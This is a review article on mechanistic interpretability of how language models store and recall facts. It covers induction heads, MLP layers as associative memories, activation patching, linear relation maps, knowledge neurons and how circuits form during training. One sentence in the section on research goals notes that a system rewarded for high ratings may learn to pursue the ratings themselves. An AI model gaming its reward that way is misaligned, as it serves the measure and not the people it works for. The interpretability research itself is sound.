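# Interpreting What Neural Networks Know: Goals, Methods and Obstacles

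## What it means to interpret what a network knows

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the goal as reverse engineering the network's computation to give a full account of it, as explicit as pseudocode if possible. Most of the networks studied are large language models. Training adjusts such a model on huge quantities of text until it predicts well how a passage will continue. The people who design the training do not write the resulting mechanisms and mostly do not understand them.

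One such model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat". Both outputs look like the same kind of plausible next-word prediction, but they depend on quite different things inside the network.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute the repetition to components called induction heads. When the text reaches a word A that has occurred before, these heads find the earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict B, the word that followed it. This rule holds for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues can test for induction heads with a repeated string of random word fragments, where memorised text doesn't help. Switching the heads off confirms their role. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models of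 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on made-up sequences when all their induction heads were made to output zeros. A 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before but still beat chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

A network has to learn from its training text that Paris is the capital of France. It could not work this out from the capitals of other countries, even if it knew all of them, because no general rule links a country to its capital.

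*Stored knowledge*, or parametric knowledge, is what a model can supply from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, without finding it in the prompt. The capital of France is an example. A *learned algorithm* is a general procedure that the network applies to many inputs, including inputs it did not see in training, such as copying a repeated phrase. A *fact* here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the contrast more precise. It describes a pure memorisation task as one in which earlier examples don't help with a new one, except by showing which answers are common. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help someone name Donovan Mitchell's team.

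A model may supply a fact in one setting and not in another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. The test examines only the model's answers, not its internals, so a failure does not prove that a fact is absent. The results are still good evidence that a model can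 have a fact in its weights without being able to produce it on request.

Many tasks require both memorised facts and a general procedure. Forming English plurals, for example, usually means adding "s", but "children" has to be memorised. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler cases in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the output became "Sacramento". The two-step procedure is general, but each step draws on a stored fact. For 36 + 59, one pathway produced a rough total near 92, while another used a memorised entry from the addition table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5), and together they gave 95. The same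 entry helped the model predict, in an academic citation, that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was from 1995. Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report a similar mix of procedure and memory in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which uses one addition mechanism for both "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?". The second question also requires the order of the days of the week, which the model can only have memorised.

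So the distinction applies better to the parts of a task than to whole tasks. It matters because the field developed around one side of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as work on the mechanisms underlying generalisation. A memorised fact fits this definition poorly, because there may be no generalisation to explain.

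### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and never replaces it outright. The running total at a given token position is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for one layer in two lines, leaving out some rescaling steps:

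$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x)$$

$$x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, which move information only from earlier token positions to later ones. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token at "is", so any information about France that it uses must reach that position, and only attention heads can move it there.

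The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It contains many neurons, and each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The neuron compares the incoming vector with its key. A close match gives a large activation $s_j$, a poor match gives one near zero, and the layer then adds to the residual stream the sum

$$\sum_j s_j v_j, \qquad s_j = \sigma(x^{\text{mid}} \cdot k_j)$$

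where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Put that way, the layer looks a good deal like a memory: present a key, get back a value. Much research on factual recall starts from this resemblance, though Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

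The vectors $k_j$ and $v_j$ are *weights*, which stay the same for every prompt. The numbers $s_j$ and the residual stream are *activations*, which the model computes afresh for each input. The link between France and Paris persists across prompts, so it must be in the weights. But researchers see activations when the model runs, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from having to work out from these what the weights store.

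### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible vectors. One example is the representation of Texas that became active on a prompt about Dallas. Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent ones, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion remains fuzzy.

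A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A toy model squeezes five features $x$ into a two-number vector $h = Wx$, then tries to recover them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and so removes some of the interference. This works well when few of the features are present at once, as is the case with facts, since hardly any passage mentions more than a handful of those a model has memorised.

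A *circuit* is a set of connected components that compute some behaviour. For example, copying repeated phrases needs two attention heads in different layers. The first writes into each position a record of the preceding token. When the current token is A, the second attends to a position where the recorded token is A and copies the token at that position.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of parts of speech. Given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", a good probe returns determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. However, a powerful enough probe may succeed by learning the task itself, whatever the activations contain. Even a modest probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

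*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a given activation. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with its saved counterpart, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model keeps track of language, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the components that select which attribute to give.

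The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore an answer, and copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. Suppose an answer depends on components A and B together. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, so a researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both. Breaking A alone ruins the answer, which shows that A matters. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one reveals its role but breaking one does not. More generally, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in idealised networks, patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions between components, and that the undetectable share grows as more components take part.

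### Where a fact is, how the network finds it, and what comes out

"Where does the model keep the capital of France?" can be read as at least three different questions, and much confusion in this literature comes from answering one and assuming the others are settled.

Interpreting how a network knows that Paris is the capital of France involves three questions. The first is which weights the fact depends on, and researchers call the search for them *localisation*. The second is how the network looks up "Paris" from "France" and "capital", which it does in stages, some in MLP layers and some in attention heads. The third is what form the answer takes in the activations after the lookup, and whether a probe can read it. Davies and Khakzar make a related distinction between semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies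 what operations it performs. Lookup is one of these operations, even when the fact retrieved is arbitrary.

Researchers can find where a network recalls a fact, and read the fact from its activations, without learning how the network retrieves it. Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, and a linear probe could read the sport from those layers' output, but they could not explain how the neurons turned a name into a sport. *Factual Association*, a course page from the university research group Bau Lab, summarises experiments in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where tracing had located it. If that is right, finding where a fact matters during a run does not show which weights to edit to change it.

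### What people want the answers for

The most immediate goal is to correct or remove some of what a model has memorised. Some of it is false, some goes out of date, and some, such as a private address, should not be there at all. Sharkey and colleagues list editing a model's parameters among the field's aims, and the hope is to change one fact without changing related ones. In a well-known example, a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. As Thane Ruthenis points out in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the edited model treated the tower as a Roman landmark but, unlike a person who really believed the tower had moved, did not bring it up when the conversation was about Rome.

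Another goal is to find out what a model knows but does not say, which safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared how well output probabilities and a probe on internal activations ranked right answers above wrong ones in three open models. The probe did better by an average of 40% in relative terms. For this goal, it may not matter where a fact is stored or how the model retrieves it, as long as researchers can read the result.

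A more ambitious hope is to specify an AI's goals precisely. People care about abstract things, such as someone's welfare or whether a request was carried out faithfully, but training can reward only what is measurable. A system rewarded for high ratings may learn to pursue the ratings themselves. Ruthenis argues that if researchers could read an AI's internal model of the world, they could find the concept they meant and define the goal in terms of it. This is demanding because the model must contain the concept, people must recognise it, and training must be able to attach a goal to it.

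The last goal is scientific discovery rather than control. Some networks predict things better than any human theory does, and Sharkey and colleagues give protein structure as an example. Such a network presumably represents something about the world that people don't yet understand. Interpreting the network would let people learn it, provided they can follow the network's concepts.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network's knowledge can be interpreted. One view is that facts are stored in a memory, mainly in the MLP layers, that people can learn to read and rewrite. After their work on athletes, Nanda and colleagues lean towards the view that the process of looking up a fact has no inner structure worth finding, and that effort should go into the representations it produces. Ruthenis holds that an AI's model of the world is the easiest part of it to interpret, easier than its plans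 or values, because different minds that study the same world should arrive at much the same concepts.

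## How a language model gets from a name to a fact

Researchers mostly agree on the outline of how a language model recalls a simple fact, even when they disagree about how much of a network's knowledge people can interpret. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a competent model continues with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the answer, since many people share each name. The model also has to produce the answer at "of", four tokens after the surname.

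In the standard account, this takes three stages. Attention heads in the first few layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that one position holds the whole name. Early MLP layers then add facts about the person to the residual stream at that position. Later attention heads carry the sport from there to "of", where it raises the score of "basketball".

The second stage has to supply more than Jordan's sport. Attention only moves information forwards, so nothing computed at "Jordan" can depend on the words "plays the sport of", which come later. The model has to use the same vector to answer a question about Jordan's country or team.

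Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2023 and comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, open models that are small and old by current standards. The outline has held up in newer models, but some details have held up less well or come only from the older models.

### The evidence for the three stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiments, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In one experiment, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens across a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, but at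 earlier layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

To find out what the subject's position contains by then, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token and applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into token probabilities. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's most probable tokens include "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while deleting attention output reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is rough, because a word can occur in a passage about someone without stating a fact about them, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the early MLP layers add most of the information about the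 subject.

For the last stage, they checked whether any attention layer's output at the final position had the model's answer as its top token. This happened for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. In the attention cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates rather than just passing on the top-ranked one. In 30% of these cases (39% in GPT-J), a head's weights also linked the subject to the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to store some factual knowledge, which complicates the common belief that it is all in the MLP layers.

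The early lookup also appears in newer models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's vectors after a given layer, so that later layers could not add to them, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. Over 2,000 facts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though a few facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. They also found that other sets of layers can often produce the same answer.

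MLP layers don't dominate equally in all models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. Early MLP layers dominated in most GPT and Llama models, but in most Qwen models, removing the output of early attention layers at the subject's last token also removed many of the subject's attributes. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a good part of their facts in attention. But in another of their experiments, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, disrupting the attention layers that seemed most important reduced the measured effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers. A simpler explanation for the first result is that early attention has to combine the tokens of the name before any layer can look it up, so removing it would remove the attributes even if every fact were in the MLP layers.

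### The athlete circuit

Geva and colleagues averaged over many kinds of fact. Nanda and colleagues studied only one, which sport an athlete played (baseball, basketball or American football), and simplified the circuit in Pythia 2.8B until little remained besides the lookup.

They worked backwards from the answer, patching in each component's output for an athlete from a different sport and letting the change affect the final scores only directly, not through other components. Only a few components mattered much. The heads among them mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, and one of these, head 20 in layer 16, also supplied several of the others. From that head's weights, Google DeepMind built a linear read-out, which is just three directions, one per sport, to compare with the vector at the last name token. Putting this read-out in place of the model's remaining computation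 on that vector lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. (The starting figure is 100% because the team kept only athletes whose sport the model got right with more than 50% probability.)

Other simplifications cost little too. The sport was still readable when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks it up whether or not the text mentions sport. Replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average did only slight damage, which means that layers 0 and 1 must already have gathered the name. When the name has just two tokens, this gathering amounts to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The two occupy separate subspaces, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. What is left is a short pipeline:

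$$\text{name} \;\rightarrow\; \text{attention layers 0 and 1} \;\rightarrow\; \text{MLP layers 2 to 6} \;\rightarrow\; \text{linear read-out} \;\rightarrow\; \text{sport}$$

In their summary, Nanda and colleagues report 86% accuracy for the read-out from head 20. In their detailed account, the fully simplified circuit reaches 85% when it stops at layer 6, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy rises gradually as layers are added, so layer 6 is a convenient stopping point rather than a sharp boundary.

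The MLP layers have to respond to the combination of first and last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model that only added up the evidence from each name would also classify anyone called Michael Duncan as a basketball player. How the layers' neurons respond to the combination remains unexplained.

They call the output of these layers a *multi-token embedding*. Every language model first looks up each token in a table to get a fixed vector, called its embedding. The table can't have an entry for "Michael Jordan", which is two tokens, so the early layers combine tokens that belong together into one vector for whatever they name. As with an ordinary embedding, this vector depends mostly on the tokens themselves, and different directions in the vector space correspond to different attributes.

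The team also tested whether early layers work this way on ordinary text. They cut the text before a token down to nine tokens or fewer and compared the resulting activations with those from the full text. The two were similar in the earliest layers, and the similarity declined gradually over the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Even at layer 0, it was often below 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. So early layers mostly, but not exclusively, process nearby tokens.

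Hochman and colleagues found little sign that the model first works out who "Michael Jordan" is and then looks up facts about him. They tried to decode the subject's full name from its vector at each layer that the lookup needed, and succeeded for only 13% of facts in Llama 3.1 and 9% in Qwen3. These low rates may partly reflect the limits of the decoding method, but a model can evidently have the attribute available without having the name in a form that this method can recover.

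### One linear map for each relation

If the vector for a person holds many attributes in different directions, then a simple operation might be enough to pick out the one that a question asks for. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a particularly simple one, a *linear relational embedding*:

$$o = W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and $o$ is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are specific to the relation and are the same for every subject. For "plays the instrument", a single $W$ and $b$ should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba.

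Hernandez and colleagues don't train $W$. They get it from the model's own computation, which is some complicated function $F$ from $s$ to $o$. Near a particular subject $s_0$, a straight-line approximation to $F$ is

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0}$$

Each entry of $W$ is the rate at which one number in the output changes as one number in the input changes. Multiplying out gives $b = F(s_0) - W s_0$. They average $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects. The averaged $W$ understates how much the output changes, so they multiply it by a constant, 2.25 in one set of GPT-J experiments. They then test the map on other subjects, because a map estimated from eight musicians would not work for a ninth if the model's computation were far from linear.

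In 48% of the 47 relations they tried, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They also used the map in reverse to calculate how to shift the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". These edits often worked, which is evidence that the model uses these directions rather than merely containing them.

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Relations whose answers are the names of people or companies generally did worst, possibly because there are too many such names for a single layer to encode linearly. A model can store or retrieve similar-looking facts quite differently.

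Later work has extended the result but has not removed this limit. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), a follow-up on GPT-J and Llama-7b, found that for some relations, such as those between forms of a word, $W$ works nearly as well without $b$. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on larger sets of facts and tested them at every layer, scoring them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layers, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These maps show that a good deal of factual information is linearly readable, but because they are trained, they are weaker evidence than the $W$ of Hernandez and colleagues about what the model itself computes.

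### Several contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several components each raise the scores of a range of tokens, and the right answer scores highest because all of them raise its score. This selection is cruder than the three-stage account suggests. In that account, the last position takes in "plays the sport of" and then selects the sport from everything available about Michael Jordan.

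They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A network could memorise the multiples of 6. It could also give a number one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither test identifies them on its own.

Since components add to the residual stream and the final step is close to linear, researchers can estimate how much each one adds to the score of each token. They can also divide a head's contribution according to which words it came from. Chughtai and colleagues did this in Pythia 2.8B for 106 prompts covering ten relations. They left out several components that lowered the answer's score, and found four kinds that raised it:

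| Component | Main source of information | Tokens it favours | Share of the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The name | Facts about the subject, relevant or not | 18% |
| Relation heads | The relation words | Many possible answers, such as sports | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | The answer, along with other candidates | 27% |
| MLP layers | Probably the relation | Many possible answers | 30% |

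A mixed head in layer 22 illustrates the addition. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the relation words lead it to add 1.082 to the score of "games" and 1.026 to that of "basketball", so on their own they would put "games" ahead of the correct answer. The name adds 0.397 to "basketball", more than to any other token. In total, the head adds 1.427 to "basketball" and 1.354 to "games".

Subject heads often supply facts that the prompt doesn't ask for. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The model's ranking of possible answers shows traces of this. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third, although Albania has no connection to the Colosseum and Rome isn't a country.

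This need not contradict the findings of Geva and colleagues. They examined the output of whole attention layers, which adds together the contributions of several heads, and that sum can look selective even when the individual contributions are not. The mechanism also runs only from a name to its attributes. Chughtai and colleagues think this partly explains why models that learn "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.

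They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but in the larger Pythia 6.9B some relation heads favoured the right sport, apparently because information about the athlete had already moved to the relation words. When the researchers blocked that movement, the preference disappeared. The heads' roles may well differ again in today's much larger models.

Related work looks for the complete set of components behind a given fact, called a *knowledge circuit*. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) extracted these circuits from GPT-2 Medium and Large for facts such as France's official language, and found that they kept over 70% of the model's original performance. The circuits included "mover" heads and "relation" heads, and the knowledge appeared to build up over several layers of both attention and MLPs.

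### How the circuit forms during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed these components through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They tested 160 facts at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model, tracing back from each output to find which heads and MLP layers had contributed to it.

The model learned facts about places, and similar facts such as an athlete's sport, before facts whose answer is a person's name, such as who directed a film. Its top guess reached 80% accuracy on the first group after about 104 billion training tokens, and on the second after about 293 billion. The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Nearly all the early ones were general heads, which contribute to many kinds of token. Most heads that contribute only to the answers for one relation or one fact became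 active later.

The heads tied to single facts changed the most. Of those active in the last intermediate checkpoint or the finished model, only a fifth were active in both. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that heads are often reassigned, but most of the training happened between the two, since the checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model after 2.7 trillion. The MLP layers' roles changed less, though this is weak evidence that the layers are more stable. As the researchers acknowledge in *Time Course MechInterp*, they treated each MLP layer as a single unit, and a unit with so many neurons is likely to look general whatever its neurons do.

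*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined models that learn new facts through further training, and also found that the make-up of the circuits changes before it settles. Mover heads, almost absent at first, became more common, while the share of relation heads fell. A circuit found at one point in training may therefore be out of date later, even if the model's answers are the same, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor or edit the model.

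### Questions that need two facts

Nanda and colleagues warn that their account may not extend to questions that need more than one fact. The obvious guess is that the model repeats the process, first looking up an intermediate entity and then using it as the subject of a second lookup. Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin fits this guess.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same order in the model it examined. By layer 5, the intermediate entity already had a high probability at the position of the first relation. The probability of the final answer began to rise after that layer, at the position of the second relation. If the model looks up facts mainly in its early layers, it may therefore identify the intermediate entity too late to look up anything about it.

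Other results don't fit a step-by-step process so well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 with a technique that inserts a vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. For two-step questions in GPT-J, the intermediate entity could first be decoded at the final position at layer 7.8 on average, and the answer at layer 8.4. For three-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 5.1, before the two intermediate entities at layers 9.9 and 10.8. If the model worked through the steps in order, the answer should appear last. However, the averages for different entities may cover different questions, and decoding an entity doesn't show that the model used it.

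Chughtai and colleagues suggest one way a model could skip the intermediate step. A prompt such as "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" contains several clues, and each might raise the score of the right city without the model ever identifying the church. If so, the model answers some two-step questions correctly by adding up the effects of separate clues rather than by looking up one fact and using it to find the next.

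Models are not very good at finding a fact that depends on another fact unless they can write out the intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's year of birth when they first had to identify someone else born in the same year. Only the largest models in the study, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, began to do better than guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. These tests measure only the models' answers, so they don't show which part of the process fails.

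## The view that facts sit in a memory that can be read and rewritten

Early MLP layers supply most of what a model recalls about a subject. The most hopeful explanation is that these layers work as an *associative memory*, a store that returns a value when given its key. If so, people should be able to read what a layer contains and change one entry without retraining the model. Bau Lab traces the mathematics of such memories to work from the early 1970s on storing pairs of vectors in a matrix.

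### Three facts in one matrix

A matrix can store facts by simple addition. Each subject gets a key vector $k_i$, and each answer gets a value vector $v_i$. Multiplying a value by its key (written as a row, $k_i^T$) gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

To retrieve an answer, multiply $W$ by a key $k$. The result contains every stored value, weighted by how much its own key overlaps with $k$:

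$$W k = \sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot k)$$

This is a *Hebbian memory*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

Suppose the memory holds three capitals. The values for Paris, Rome and Madrid all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The keys are (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Italy and (0.6, 0.8) for Spain, so Spain's key overlaps with both of the others. Each key then gives these scores:

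| Key | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The correct capital scores highest every time. The *margin* is the difference between its score and the next highest. Keys at right angles to each other would not interfere, but only two keys can be at right angles in two dimensions.

Squaring the overlaps can reduce the interference. An overlap of 1 stays at 1, while 0.8 falls to 0.64 and 0.6 to 0.36, which raises the margins to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36. Small overlaps shrink the most proportionally, which matters when thousands of facts each add a little interference. A single matrix can't square the overlaps because it is linear, but an MLP layer is non-linear and can do something similar.

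### From text patterns to knowledge neurons

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the key and value vectors of single MLP neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

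The value vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token to which a neuron's value vector gave the highest score matched the actual next token of the neuron's top text up to 3.5% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but for most neurons the two tokens didn't match. A layer also uses many entries at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

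A text that ends in "substitutes" is not a fact about the world. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of "Dublin":

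$$\text{attribution} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the normal activation. To filter out neurons that respond only to the wording, they repeated this with about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They called these *knowledge neurons* and found 4.13 per fact on average. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

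Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by just 1.5%. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the knowledge neurons' value vectors and adding a multiple of the new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. That is a striking result for about four neurons out of nearly 37,000. But zeroing a fact's neurons removed less than a third of the right answer's probability on average, so much of what supports the answer must be elsewhere.

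### Do these neurons track facts or wording?

The same search finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely. It also made the word "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to follow which words tend to occur together. The effect was weak, changing the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which they don't count as knowledge.

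The finding about grammar only slightly weakens the idea of an associative memory, because such a memory can hold any association, including the one between "these" and plural nouns. The more serious problem is that the neuron for a fact should stay the same however someone phrases the question.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with three search methods. For 77% of the facts they tried in LLaMA3-8B, all three methods found largely different neurons for different phrasings. The percentage depends on where they set the cut-off, but even for the facts that passed, fewer than a fifth of the neurons turned up for more than one phrasing. When they erased the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact, the erasure carried over to other phrasings only 4% of the time. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised this to 40% but also doubled the model's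 perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that knowledge neurons direct information rather than store it. It repeated the search for these neurons on one layer with 20 prompts, and the same eight neurons appeared for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the criticism of the method is sound, because attribution measures how much a neuron influences an answer, and a neuron can have a large influence without storing anything about the answer.

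There is some evidence on the other side. Juneja and Agarwal (2022), in *Finding patterns in Knowledge Attribution for Transformers*, searched a multilingual version of BERT for the neurons involved in recalling France's capital. English and French prompts shared about as many neurons as two sets of English prompts did, though this is less convincing because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in both languages. They also found neurons common to the capitals of France and Germany, which suggests that some of these neurons represent the relation "capital of" rather than any one fact. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, found that strengthening recall through knowledge neurons improved a model's reasoning and suppressing it made the reasoning worse, so the neurons seem to matter for more than completing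 one familiar sentence.

The best reply comes from work on neurons tied to a subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently for each entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall score for Obama from 1 to 0.12 and left its score for Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

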